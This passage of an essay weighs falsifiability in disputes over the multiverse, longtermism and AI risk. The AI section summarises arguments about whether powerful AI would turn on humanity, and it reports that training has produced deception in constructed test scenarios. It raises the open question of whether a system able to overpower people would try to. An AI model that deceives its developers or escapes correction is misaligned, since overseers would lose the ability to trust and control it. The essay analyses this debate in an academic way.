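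Both sides also rely on conventions about what to assume at the start. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most possible goals that would make a system act friendly would lead to bad results in a much more powerful one. This requires some way of counting possible goals, and training does not pick goals at random. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings in cookies might be a poisoner, but we do not suspect him without specific evidence. This puts the burden of proof on the people who warn of danger, which makes sense for cookies but not for a new bridge, where the engineer has to show that it is safe before it opens.

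A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Barnett and colleagues insist on empirical evidence alone. Other defenders of the book answer that we can learn little about the first system that could defeat us from our success in controlling weak ones. Barnett and colleagues doubt there will be such a sharp break between weak and dangerous systems. They expect systems of intermediate power, which developers can observe and correct.

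By 2026, researchers had tested some parts of the claim. Training sometimes produces behaviour developers did not want, including deception in scenarios researchers constructed. Developers have also made successive models much better at following instructions. Nobody had tested whether a system able to overpower humanity would try to, or whether corrections that work on weaker systems would still work on it.

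### What the questions settle and leave open

In physics, the four questions settle part of the dispute. Citing Popper does not settle whether the multiverse is science, because his criterion concerns logic. Ellis and Silk's rule is stricter, and they would have to defend it by its results. Dawid does not say that elegance is enough. It remains open how much arguments like his can raise a theory's probability, and which past theories to judge them by. String theorists could narrow the dispute by saying how they would respond to the discovery of an isolated family of five particles, and how many years they would spend looking for a model that allowed it.

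In the dispute over longtermism, we can use the questions to separate the moral rules, which no observation could refute, from the forecasts, some of which people can check. Chugg's complaint is stronger against someone who raises the number of future people after losing an argument than against someone who fixes the number first. Answering the questions does not settle whether to prefer a small chance of an enormous benefit to the near certainty of saving three people.

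In the dispute over AI, critics are wrong to call the prediction unfalsifiable, but they can fairly make that complaint about much of the evidence offered for it. Each side could write down which behaviour it expects from the next, more capable systems, and which would surprise it. They would still disagree about how much we can learn from those systems about one that people could no longer switch off, and about who should bear the burden of proof in the meantime.
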